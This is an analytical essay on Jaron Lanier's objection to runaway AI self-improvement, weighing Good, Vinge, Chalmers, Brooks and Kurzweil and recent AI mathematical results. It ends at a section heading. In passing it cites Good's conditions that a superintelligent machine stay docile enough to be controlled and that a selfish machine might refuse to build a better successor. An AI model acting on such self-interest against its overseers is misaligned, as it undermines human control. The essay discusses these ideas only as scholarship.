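# Runaway self-improvement in computers, and whether people can write the software that starts it

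## What is the claim, and what did Jaron Lanier object to?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds a better one. People who expect this process often expect it to become a runaway, in which earlier improvements would speed up later ones without a matching rise in human effort or hardware, and machines would soon far outdo their makers. The statistician I. J. Good described this prospect in the 1960s and named it the "intelligence explosion". In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) objected that somebody has to write the software that starts the process, and that people had shown no sign of being able to. He added that the expectation was already doing harm, because those who held it put up with bad software.

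A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. Software means programs, and hardware means the physical machine that runs them, such as its chips, memory and disks. A successor could run the same program on a faster chip, or a better program on the same chip. The first program in a chain of self-improvement is the seed software, which older writing calls "seed AI". People must supply it, because no earlier machine exists to do so. Lanier didn't use the terms "seed" or "recursive self-improvement", but his objection concerns both ideas.

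The dispute involves three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether people can write the seed software that would start the process. The second is whether, if they can, its improvements would then lead to further improvements. The third is whether the prospect of runaway self-improvement excuses faulty software now.

### The author and the essay

Lanier coined the term "virtual reality" and founded VPL, the first business to try to build it, according to Harvey Blume's review of the essay in The American Prospect. By 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a project to let people in different places meet in one simulated room over the Internet. He was also a musician, and he was not opposed to computers.

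Lanier had worked on the problem he complained about. *Artificial Stupidity* (2001), Cave's profile of him, describes a young programmer who was sure he could cure software of "brittleness", Lanier's word for its tendency to fail outright when something small is wrong. His mentor was the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. "I ultimately didn't pull it off," Lanier told Cave. His experience gives the complaint some weight, but one programmer's failure is weak evidence about what all programmers can do.

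Edge, an online forum where scientists and technologists publish essays and answer one another, published Lanier's essay of about 9,000 words in September 2000. Its current page is dated November, but *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2001), a reprint on the website KurzweilAI.net, gives September, and Molloy (2000) was already discussing the essay on a mailing list on 26 September. Wired magazine ran a version in December with the subtitle "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines", which is preserved in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008). Lanier explained that he called the essay half a manifesto because a full one would also have described the humane computer culture that he saw growing up independently of the technological elite.

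### Cybernetic totalism

In his essay, Lanier objected to much more than the idea of self-improving computers. He criticised a set of beliefs he called cybernetic totalism, after cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's study of feedback and control in machines and living things. He thought cybernetics was a great metaphor but objected to "treating it as the only metaphor". His partial list has six beliefs. The first three are that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are no more than such patterns, and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. The fourth is that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture, and the fifth is that Moore's law will speed up gains in the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. The sixth and most dramatic is that computers will soon overwhelm people and remake life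 and matter, a change expected, in Lanier's words, "maybe in about the year 2020". That year passed without any such event, which counts against the timetable but doesn't settle whether the mechanism could work.

Moore's law, in the form Lanier used, is the observation that computation gets roughly twice as fast for a given cost every year and a half or so. At that rate, speed doubles twenty times in thirty years, which multiplies it by 2<sup>20</sup>, or a little over a million. Lanier therefore supposed that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product by about 2030. He did not dispute the hardware trend, but he denied that software improves because hardware does. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, which he wrote that November, he made the same distinction between quantity and quality, arguing that bigger and faster computers do not by themselves produce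 an exponentially better computer science.

Lanier's postscript was about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best known of the people he had in mind. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had recently brought the forecast to a wide audience. Lanier also named the roboticist Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. These three mostly welcomed what they foresaw, but Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, did not. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in WIRED in April 2000, Joy wrote that Kurzweil had given him part of the book before publication and that reading it had deepened his unease.

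Kurzweil welcomed the machines and Joy feared them, but both assumed they were coming. Lanier disputed that assumption, so his objection, if it is sound, weakens both Kurzweil's hope and Joy's fear. According to Cave, Joy condemned science for what it could do, while Lanier condemned it for not recognising what it could not do. Lanier also feared that expensive biotechnology would divide the very rich from everyone else until the two hardly seemed one species. He expected great and sudden changes, but he did not expect computers to bring them about unaided.

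### Three claims in one passage

Lanier discusses self-improvement in only a few sentences. He placed them under "Belief #2", that people are no more than patterns of information, because he thought every totalist forecast relied on artificial intelligence. They contain three claims, one that he attributes to the believers and two of his own.

The runaway claim is that computers smart enough to design their own successors will start a process that leads to "God-like omniscience after a number of ever swifter passages" from one generation to the next. Lanier reports this view in an "if" clause, and in that passage he does not dispute that the later steps would follow from the first. Those steps depend on three assumptions. Each machine must be better than its predecessor at designing machines, since being better at other things would not keep the chain going. Each round must take less time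 than the last. And the series must go very far before anything stops it. "God-like omniscience" is Lanier's own, somewhat mocking phrase. A believer could drop omniscience and still hold that a runaway would end well above human ability.

In the postscript, Lanier did challenge the last of these assumptions, with a joke about dinosaurs. Competition made them larger, probably at an accelerating rate, and a dinosaur that reasoned like Kurzweil might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon. The growth was real, but it ended. This is a fair warning against assuming that a trend will continue, though it gives no reason to think that runaway self-improvement in machines would stop at any particular point.

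**The missing seed.** Lanier objected that someone has to write the software that begins the process, and that "humans have given absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". The first point is close to a truism, since a chain of machines that build machines needs a first link. The second is a claim about people's track record as of 2000, not a proof that they could never write a program able to design a better one. Computer science does have impossibility proofs, such as Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Lanier offered no such proof, and a single working example would be enough to refute his second point.

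A lack of evidence can still support a conclusion. The support is stronger when people have looked long and hard, and Lanier could point to decades in which researchers had tried and failed to give computers common sense. It is weaker if future methods turn out to be unlike the ones that failed. Lanier's own claims vary in strength. He calls it "essentially impossible" to get computers to do complex tasks reliably, without crashes or security breaches, in a way that people can later modify, but in the next sentence he allows that programmers can approximate the goal at great expense. Elsewhere he asks whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes or because of something in the nature of software. He leaves the question open and claims only "metaphorical support" for the second, gloomier answer. He also predicts that computers will not become superintelligent engineers, provided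 that the last half century of software is a guide to the next. Cave omits this condition and so overstates Lanier's position, summing it up as the view that code cannot keep pace with processing power "and it never will".

If people can't write the software that starts runaway self-improvement, Lanier noted, believers can still expect computers to "somehow become smart on their own" and write their own software. His "somehow" points out that this leaves the process unexplained. He thought his colleagues filled that gap with the speed gains from Moore's law and with evolution, which means varying programs, keeping the ones that do best, and repeating. Lanier had enjoyed taking part in evolutionary research and found some isolated results impressive, but after more than ten years of such work he saw nothing that made software in general better, so he wouldn't count on evolution to write code.

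Lanier's remark about what humans can write is the weakest part of his objection, because people do not have to write a program by hand. They can instead write a much simpler program that searches for the one they want, or adjusts it bit by bit until it works. They need not understand the result or be able to write it themselves. Only Lanier's doubts about evolution and speed apply to this case, and those rested on the experiments of the time.

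Lanier said his primary objection was pragmatic. He wrote that believers live "with their heads in the future" and so accept obvious flaws in present software for the sake of a world that may never arrive. His everyday examples included the Microsoft Word features that guess what the user meant to type. In another essay, *Agents of Alienation*, he called the idea of "intelligent agents", programs that act on a person's behalf, "both wrong and evil".

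Lanier's pragmatic objection does not depend on whether people can write the software that starts a runaway. Even if a runaway were coming in 2050, the people who shipped bad word processors in 2000 would still have served their customers badly. Nor would the absence of a runaway prove that belief in one made the word processors bad, since haste or cost might explain them equally well. Lanier needs separate evidence for his claim that the belief produces poor software and for his judgement that poor software now is a bad trade for a possible runaway later.

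### Real computers and ideal ones

Lanier thought the most likely flaw in the forecasts was that the forecasters had "confused ideal computers with real computers, which behave differently". An ideal computer, the kind in a theorist's argument, carries out every instruction exactly, never breaks down, and will run any program that someone can specify. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, he says that real computers break for reasons engineers cannot always analyse, and that they are hard to improve, largely because of "legacy and lock-in", the old code and old choices that everything newer has come to depend on. Thought experiments about a machine that rewrites itself usually involve an ideal computer, but the seed would have to run on a real one.

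Lanier asked readers to evaluate this point separately from his "admittedly provocative" views on the first five beliefs, including those on consciousness. The request is reasonable because the process he describes requires a machine to design a better machine, but not to feel anything while doing so. Readers can therefore agree or disagree with him about the state of software, and about whether a computer could design its successor, whatever they believe about machine consciousness.

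His critics did not always distinguish between the two. Rodney Brooks, then director of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, said that Lanier "turns out to be a closet Searlean", and Kurzweil repeated the remark with approval in *One Half an Argument*, his reply to the essay, published by Edge. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a computer is like a person who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) thought Searle could not accept that anything except real neurons could produce consciousness and understanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lanier had criticised by name, was more curt. "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to," he wrote, in a line that Du Pasquier (2002) passed on to a mailing list.

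Dennett asked one useful question: did Lanier think the totalists' dream was impossible, or did he think people should refuse to follow them because they might succeed? McCarty (2000) quoted it at more length in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. Dennett's best reading was a mixture of the two, that the totalists are wrong about what they will get, and that people who take them seriously will end up making something else that is bad. That fits the pragmatic objection well. On the missing seed, Lanier answered that nobody had yet produced one.

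## How would machines that design their successors become almost all-knowing?

Lanier stated the runaway claim in one clause that ends in "God-like omniscience". Believers in a runaway, starting with Good, had argued for it at more length. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation.

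### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that later writers quote. It has four steps.

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
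4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good expected people to build an ultraintelligent machine partly for economic reasons. He thought a machine with only ordinary intellect would not be worth its price, but that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". To suggest what the ultraintelligent machine might be worth, he cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. The factor of two was a guess. Good also guessed that people would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century, but they did not.

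Lanier's objection that people lack the software to start the process is a serious problem for Good's version, because people would have to build the first machine unaided, and that machine must already surpass everyone at everything.

There is also a gap between the third step and the fourth, because a machine could beat every human designer and still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled this gap in *The Singularity*. He argued that because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is among the machines people can design. The machine is a better designer than people are, so it can improve on the best of those machines, and therefore on itself. Its successor is a better designer again, so the same reasoning applies to it.

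Machines that design their successors can keep improving only if a cleverer designer can always find a better design. Some fields have a limit. A bright child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a more intelligent player can't do better. Machine design may have a limit too, though nobody has shown that it is anywhere near what people can achieve.

Good's third step also concerns what a machine could do, but his fourth concerns what would happen. Good (1962) had noticed this difference, writing that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He suggested that people could avoid this problem by letting the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers took the problem more seriously and thought motives were the most likely obstacle to a runaway, because people or their machines might choose not to build the next generation.

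### Vinge's shorter time scale

Good's four steps set no time limit, so an explosion that took ten thousand years would satisfy all of them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected progress to be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. He saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Lanier's phrase "ever swifter passages" describes the same idea.

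Vinge drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection is slow because it tests each change on living animals. People can imagine the results of an action, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as people are from the lower animals. The analogy is a fair reason to expect one large jump in speed, but a weaker reason to expect another with every later generation of machines, since the change from natural selection to imagination happened once.

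Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, dates he based largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He was less confident about software, which he expected to involve "lots of false starts and experimentation". He also described a world without runaway self-improvement, in which people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, hardware would stop improving, and people would have some very powerful machines that they could not develop further. Seven years later, Lanier made a similar complaint, but he expected hardware to keep improving while software did not.

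Vinge and Lanier also agreed that speed is a poor substitute for quality. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. "Strong superhumanity", in his terms, would need a better kind of mind. Lanier made the same distinction about computers in general.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

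Chalmers set out the argument most carefully and identified where it could fail. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

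One of his arguments for the arrival of AI was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. For the step from AI to AI+, he relied on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain in a computer is not obviously extendible, because a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning procedure and run it for longer.

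Chalmers was closer to Lanier on the seed software than one might expect. He wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was software rather than hardware, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow. He doubted that direct programming would succeed. He also pointed out that a system with general abilities well below a person's could start the chain if it could improve itself or design a better system.

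The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. David Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis. Without it, each machine could be more intelligent than the last, but the series might never get far above its starting point. Suppose that every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. The forty-ninth generation is then more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, because 1.1<sup>49</sup> is about 107. Now suppose that a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but they never get more than about 21% above where they began.

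Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of the obstacles that arise from the nature of intelligence. He answered that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in design. His example was Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing comparable. The example is suggestive, but it cannot show that gains are proportionate, because nobody knows by what percentage Turing exceeded the average. Any such percentage also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admitted that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one.

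He therefore restated the argument without the word "intelligence". It needs only some ability whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the power to create systems with that ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. The proportion has to hold only for enough generations to produce machines whose ability is far above people's. The restated argument supports a weaker conclusion, because machines might become superb programmers without improving at science, politics or war.

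The philosopher David Thorstad replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the whole idea rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom had adequately defended them. Those assumptions are the right target for criticism. Proportionality is an empirical claim, so measurements of AI research bear on it more directly than any definition of intelligence does.

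### How long each round takes

Chalmers gave an example in which infinitely many generations fit into four years. The first round of design takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, so the total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. After ten rounds, the total is about a day and a half short of four years. In general, if the first round takes *T* years and each later round takes *r* times as long as the one before, with *r* below 1, all the rounds together take *T*/(1 − *r*) years.

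The result changes completely with *r*. In every case in the table, the first round takes two years and each round is assumed to bring a 10% gain, so 49 rounds bring a hundredfold improvement.

| Length of each round after the first | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 49 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Half the previous round | Just under 4 years | Just under 4 years |
| A tenth less than the previous round | 13 years | Just under 20 years |
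| The same as the previous round | 20 years | 98 years |
| Half as long again as the previous round | 227 years | About 1.7 billion years |

Every row has the same machines, each 10% better than its maker. If the rounds stay the same length, progress is steady, and if they lengthen, it slows almost to a stop. Even if the rounds shorten, improvement may not become infinite by any particular date. Suppose the *n*th round took 2/*n* years, so that the rounds lasted 2 years, 1 year, two-thirds of a year, half a year and so on. Progress would keep speeding up for ever. The first 49 rounds would take only about nine years, but the total time would grow without limit as the rounds continued.

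The halving in Chalmers's example comes entirely from speed. Each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last and also twice as fast, and a designer that thinks twice as fast does two years of work in one. He called this doubling a "speed explosion", credited the argument for it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and noted that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. To conclude that AI++ would come soon after AI+, he had to add the premise that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to critics, defines a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", which makes speed part of the definition.

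Design is only part of each round of improvement. If a new processor takes a day to design and three months to manufacture, doubling the designer's speed saves half a day. The problems may also get harder as the easy improvements run out. Good's premises don't address either point, and Chalmers's proportionality thesis covers how good the next machine can be, not how long it takes to produce. In a 1996 article, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the halving argument to predict a singularity by 2021. According to Chalmers, he later marked the article "obsolete" and stopped endorsing the estimate and the argument from hardware trends.

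### Limits that no program escapes

Even if each round of design takes less time than the last and the machines far surpass people, becoming almost all-knowing is a further step, and both mathematics and physics present obstacles to it.

The clearest case is Turing's proof that no tester can always work out whether a program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that runs the tester on the program's own text and then does the opposite of the result. The program would loop for ever if the result was "stops", and stop if the result was "loops". Either result would be wrong, so the tester cannot exist. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. A related theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out any general test of whether a program's behaviour meets a given description. No machine, however advanced, can therefore have a method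 that checks every possible successor. A machine can still check particular successors, and it can design ones that are easy to check.

Other problems have a solution but take too long to solve. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the solver must make *n* yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Many problems in planning and chip design translate into such puzzles. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations of choices. With 100 choices, a computer that tried a billion billion combinations every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A computer a million times faster, the improvement that Lanier expected by about 2030, would finish in two weeks, but with twenty more choices it would also need about 40,000 years. Practical programs are often much faster, because most real puzzles have some structure that a clever method can use.

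For decades many computer scientists assumed that the worst 3-SAT puzzles would always take exponential time, meaning time that multiplies by some fixed factor with each added choice. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, explains how the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted that assumption in October 2026. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, credits the discovery to an internal research version of its Claude model. The running time still grows quickly, but its exponent grows more slowly than *n*, the number of choices.

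A supposed limit on all programs thus turned out not to be one, but this removed no practical barrier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method is the same as trying every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> choices and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large.

Nobody has yet proved that 3-SAT lacks a fast method, one whose time grows only as a fixed power of *n*. This is the question of whether P equals NP. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was 96% confident that no such method exists. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after the October result, then raised it a little in November, when AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related limit. Their proofs concern the permanent,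 a number calculated from an *n*-by-*n* grid of entries. Any fixed scheme of additions and multiplications that computes it must grow faster than every fixed power of *n*, including any scheme devised by the systems' successors.

### The Fourier transform: a barrier falls and a floor appears

The Fourier transform is a still better example, because within seven weeks AI broke one supposed limit and then found the real one. The transform takes *N* measurements, such as samples of a sound, and works out how strong each frequency in them is. Calculating it directly from the definition takes about *N*<sup>2</sup> operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about *N* log *N*, where the logarithm is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach *N*. For a million samples, this cuts a trillion operations to about 20 million. MRI scanners and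 mobile phones depend on the fast Fourier transform.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI, including methods for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers in fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Specialists had widely thought that *n* log *n* was the best possible for multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gave the new running time as *n* times the logarithm to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". The smaller exponent would not save even one operation on a million samples. He knew of no direct practical use for the result, but it showed that a barrier from the 1960s was not fundamental.

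OpenAI's proof of 24 November went much further on both the upper and lower bounds. It uses the standard linear-circuit model, which Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. A circuit starts from the samples, and each gate multiplies two available values by constants and adds the results. OpenAI proved that roughly *N* times the square root of log *N* gates are enough to compute the transform, and that no circuit can do it with fewer than a constant times that number. Earlier proofs of a minimum relied on restrictions, such as a ban on large constants, but this one needs none. A computer program checked the proof line by line, and a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt that check at home in about four hours.

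Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, called the matching lower bound "the real shock". For a million samples, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, and its square root is roughly 4.5. Maier therefore puts the largest possible saving over the 1965 method at a factor of four to five, before allowing for constants. A designer a billion times more intelligent than any person would face the same minimum. This minimum holds only within the model, which counts gates and ignores the time spent moving data. In a real computer, moving data often takes longer than the computation itself, so a cleverer designer might still save time there.

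The October result gives some support to Good, because a machine made progress where human experts had made none for sixty years. The November result counts against omniscience, and against any forecast that assumes algorithms can improve without end, because it leaves almost no room for improvement on this task within this model.

### What thinking alone cannot supply

Knowing about the world also requires information from the world. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measurements a million times more precise extend a forecast by only about forty days, because a million is about twenty doublings. For the same reason, a million times more speed adds only about twenty choices to a 3-SAT puzzle. Real forecasts would gain less than forty days, because the smallest disturbances in the air grow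 fastest.

Some facts take years to learn by experiment. It is hard to find out in less than twenty years whether a drug causes harm after twenty years of use, unless someone has a model of the body accurate enough to replace the patients. Vinge's point about imagination applies here, since a better mind can replace many trials with thought. But people or machines have to build the model from observations and check it against new ones.

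Physics sets the final limits. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat. In the four-year example, the thirtieth round would have to finish in about a tenth of a second, and the sixtieth in the time light takes to travel three centimetres, roughly the width of a chip. Infinitely many rounds are impossible, as Chalmers acknowledged.

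He added that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, and a comparison with chips supports this. Nerve signals travel at about a hundred metres a second at most, and a nerve cell fires at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip's circuits can switch billions of times a second.

### Far above people without omniscience

Someone who believes Good's conclusion can accept all of these limits. People cannot solve undecidable problems or forecast the weather a year ahead either, yet they are far more capable than mice. A machine would likewise not need to escape these limits to far surpass people, which is all Good's conclusion requires. Nothing in the theory of computation or in physics limits machines to near-human ability.

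Mathematical results from 2026 are direct evidence that abilities above the human level are possible. OpenAI settled how fast large grids of numbers can be multiplied, a question open since the late 1960s, on the same day that it settled a question about the Fourier transform. Aaronson had not expected the multiplication proof to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP. Such results show that machines can surpass the best human work in one field, but Good's definition requires more, and the results are not yet an example of machines designing a chain of successors. Aaronson thought that the week felt like the beginning of a singularity, and hoped it would "merely" be one for hard mathematical problems. Chalmers's restatement would allow for a runaway that narrow.

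A hundredfold gain needs only 49 rounds of 10% each, so the impossibility of infinitely many rounds doesn't rule it out. The limits have more effect on how long it takes. Suppose that each round takes half as long as the last, starting at two years as before, but that manufacturing and experiments prevent any round from taking less than a month. The 49 rounds then take about seven and a half years instead of four. With a minimum of six months they take about 26 years, and with a minimum of two years they take 98.

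## Is software bound to stay as unreliable as Lanier said?

Lanier's doubt about the seed software came from a wider complaint that chips had improved exponentially but people had not learned to write programs much better. He called this "the Great Shame of computer science". If he was right, a program that could design its own successor would be an extraordinary exception, and its successors might have the same trouble writing programs.

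### From an hour to overnight

Lanier's main example was a program that read every file on his laptop and built an index so that he could search their contents. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop with far more storage, and the indexing ran overnight. Lanier saw a "reverse Moore's Law" in such cases, with software getting slower and more bloated as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, until it has used up the gain. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition, translation and large databases had improved.

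One cause he gave is mathematical. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the time it takes to solve. Suppose a program compares every file with every other file, so doubling the number of files quadruples the work. If the number of files and the speed of the computer both double ten times, the work grows about a millionfold but the speed only about a thousandfold, so the job takes about a thousand times as long as before.

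Lanier also blamed uneven progress in hardware, because disks had grown faster than the connections that carry data to and from them. Larger programs also tend to contain more code from earlier projects, so programmers spend more time on small incompatibilities between pieces written for different purposes. They rarely have time to make the next programmer's job easier. Lanier thought such failings might arise "even if non-human agents were writing the code", which would make them a problem for self-improving machines too.

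The indexing program is weaker evidence than it looks. The time needed to build an index is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the mathematical cause explains little of the delay. If the new disk held a hundred times as much data and the computer read it ten times as fast, a one-hour job would take ten hours without any fault in the program. The program did need a better method, such as re-reading only the files that had changed, as Apple's Spotlight search did from 2005.

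Lanier's point about brittleness is stronger. One wrong character can stop a million-line program, whereas a bridge with one loose bolt stays up. Lanier (2003), in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me*, traced this to protocols, the exact formats that must be set in advance between two pieces of software. He wrote that small programs work as their designers intend, but brittleness dominates as they grow. He wanted the parts of a large program to recognise one another approximately, as face-tracking software recognises a face, so that small errors would do little harm.

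In Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation* (2006), Lanier explained why brittleness hinders improvement. He argued that living things can adapt because small changes in causes produce small changes in results often enough, while in software they produce big changes too often. This is his best argument against programs that evolve, because random edits to code would mostly break it. It is weaker against a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, since those can change by tiny amounts.

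Lanier thought old code would be very hard to escape. Parts of a computer system that change quickly, such as web pages, rest on parts that change slowly, such as the operating system, and he knew of no part that could change both quickly and greatly. He compared this to germs, which soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Apple did replace the core of the Macintosh operating system in 2001, so people can sometimes change the slow parts. But the new core descended from UNIX, the 1970s system that Lanier hated, and in 2006 he was still cursing UNIX while he repaired the music software on his Mac.

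Sky Lemon, in *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, quoted Lanier in 2003 as predicting that, without a new approach, people would not write programs of more than about 10 million lines. That forecast was wrong. The core of Linux, a free relative of UNIX, now has about 40 million lines, and its programmers did not adopt his approach. Much of that code runs particular devices, so no single computer uses all of it.

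### Human error or the nature of software

Lanier never settled whether software is unreliable because of human error or because of an intrinsic difficulty. He wrote that if the forecasts of Kurzweil and others had any credibility, this was "the single most important question related to the future of mankind". The answer affects both the seed software and the runaway self-improvement. If the cause is human error, a machine that made fewer mistakes than people do could escape the problem, but an intrinsic difficulty would slow every generation of machines.

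The computer scientist Fred Brooks (not Rodney Brooks, who replied to Lanier) had given a partial answer years before. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties lie in the ideas a program expresses: what it should do, what data it needs, and how its rules fit together. Accidental difficulties come from the means of expressing those ideas, such as awkward programming languages and slow machines.

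Brooks used this division to set a limit on progress. If accidental difficulties take up a fraction *a* of the effort, removing all of them multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). Removing half the work doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain requires removing nine-tenths. Brooks thought earlier inventions had already removed most of the accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which spare programmers from writing the machine's own instructions, had made them at least five times as productive. He therefore predicted that no single invention would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

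He named four properties that make the essential part hard.

- **Complexity:** A large program has few repeated parts, because programmers merge any two that are alike.
- **Conformity:** It must fit the arbitrary rules of institutions and of other software.
- **Changeability:** People keep altering successful software because they can.
- **Invisibility:** No drawing captures a program as a floor plan captures a building.

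Lanier's trouble with old code comes mostly from conformity and changeability, and a cleverer programmer would face both.

Brooks was nevertheless less gloomy than Lanier. He thought hardware was the anomaly, since no other technology had become a million times better value in thirty years. Software compares reasonably well with cars or buildings. He also expected steady, disciplined work in many areas to bring the tenfold improvement that no single invention would.

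Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how a computer could write ordinary programs from a statement of the problem, but AI models now do this routinely. He expected little from AI because the "hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it," and that reason has held up better.

### Kurzweil's figures

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, denied that software had stood still. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while processors' value for money doubled about every year. His evidence was that teams of three or four people could now do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If "a few months" means three or four, productivity had grown by a factor of at least nine to sixteen, compared with the factor of eighteen that doubling every six years would give over 25 years.

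The estimate fits what he remembers, but he is one developer recalling his own teams. The estimate also supports Lanier's main point. At those rates, programmers would become 32 times as productive over thirty years, while processors would become about a billion times better value. Over a decade, the software gain is about threefold, well within Brooks's limit. Kurzweil and Lanier agreed that software lagged behind hardware, though they disagreed about whether it was improving.

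Kurzweil's speech-recognition example is better evidence, because others could check the products. Between 1985 and 2001, the price of a program fell from $5,000 to $50, its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000, and the training it needed fell from three hours to five minutes. The 1985 program was fairly inaccurate and could not handle continuous speech, while the 2001 program could and was much more accurate. Faster chips explain part of this improvement, and part of the fall in price came from spreading development costs over more buyers. Lanier had already conceded that speech recognition had improved. Kurzweil also made the more interesting remark that the methods of his field, pattern recognition, could handle complexity without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. Two years later, Lanier was recommending pattern recognition for much the same reason.

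Kurzweil also pointed to the software that landed a growing share of aircraft, and said he knew of no crash it had caused. This is his strongest example, because one dependable program is enough to refute Lanier's claim that dependable software is "essentially impossible". It doesn't refute Lanier's milder claim that reliability comes only at great expense. Aviation software is expensive, and its makers change it slowly because they have to run new checks for each change, whereas Lanier wanted software that was easy to modify.

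Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase for the outlook of specialists who are too absorbed in today's difficulties to see where their field is going. He recalled biochemists who, after spending a year in the 1980s transcribing a ten-thousandth of the human genome, could not believe that the rest would take only fifteen more years. They were wrong, but a physicist who doubted in 1960 that fusion power was near would have been right. Engineer's pessimism is therefore not evidence that Lanier was mistaken, though it might explain why if he was.

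### Reliable results from unreliable parts

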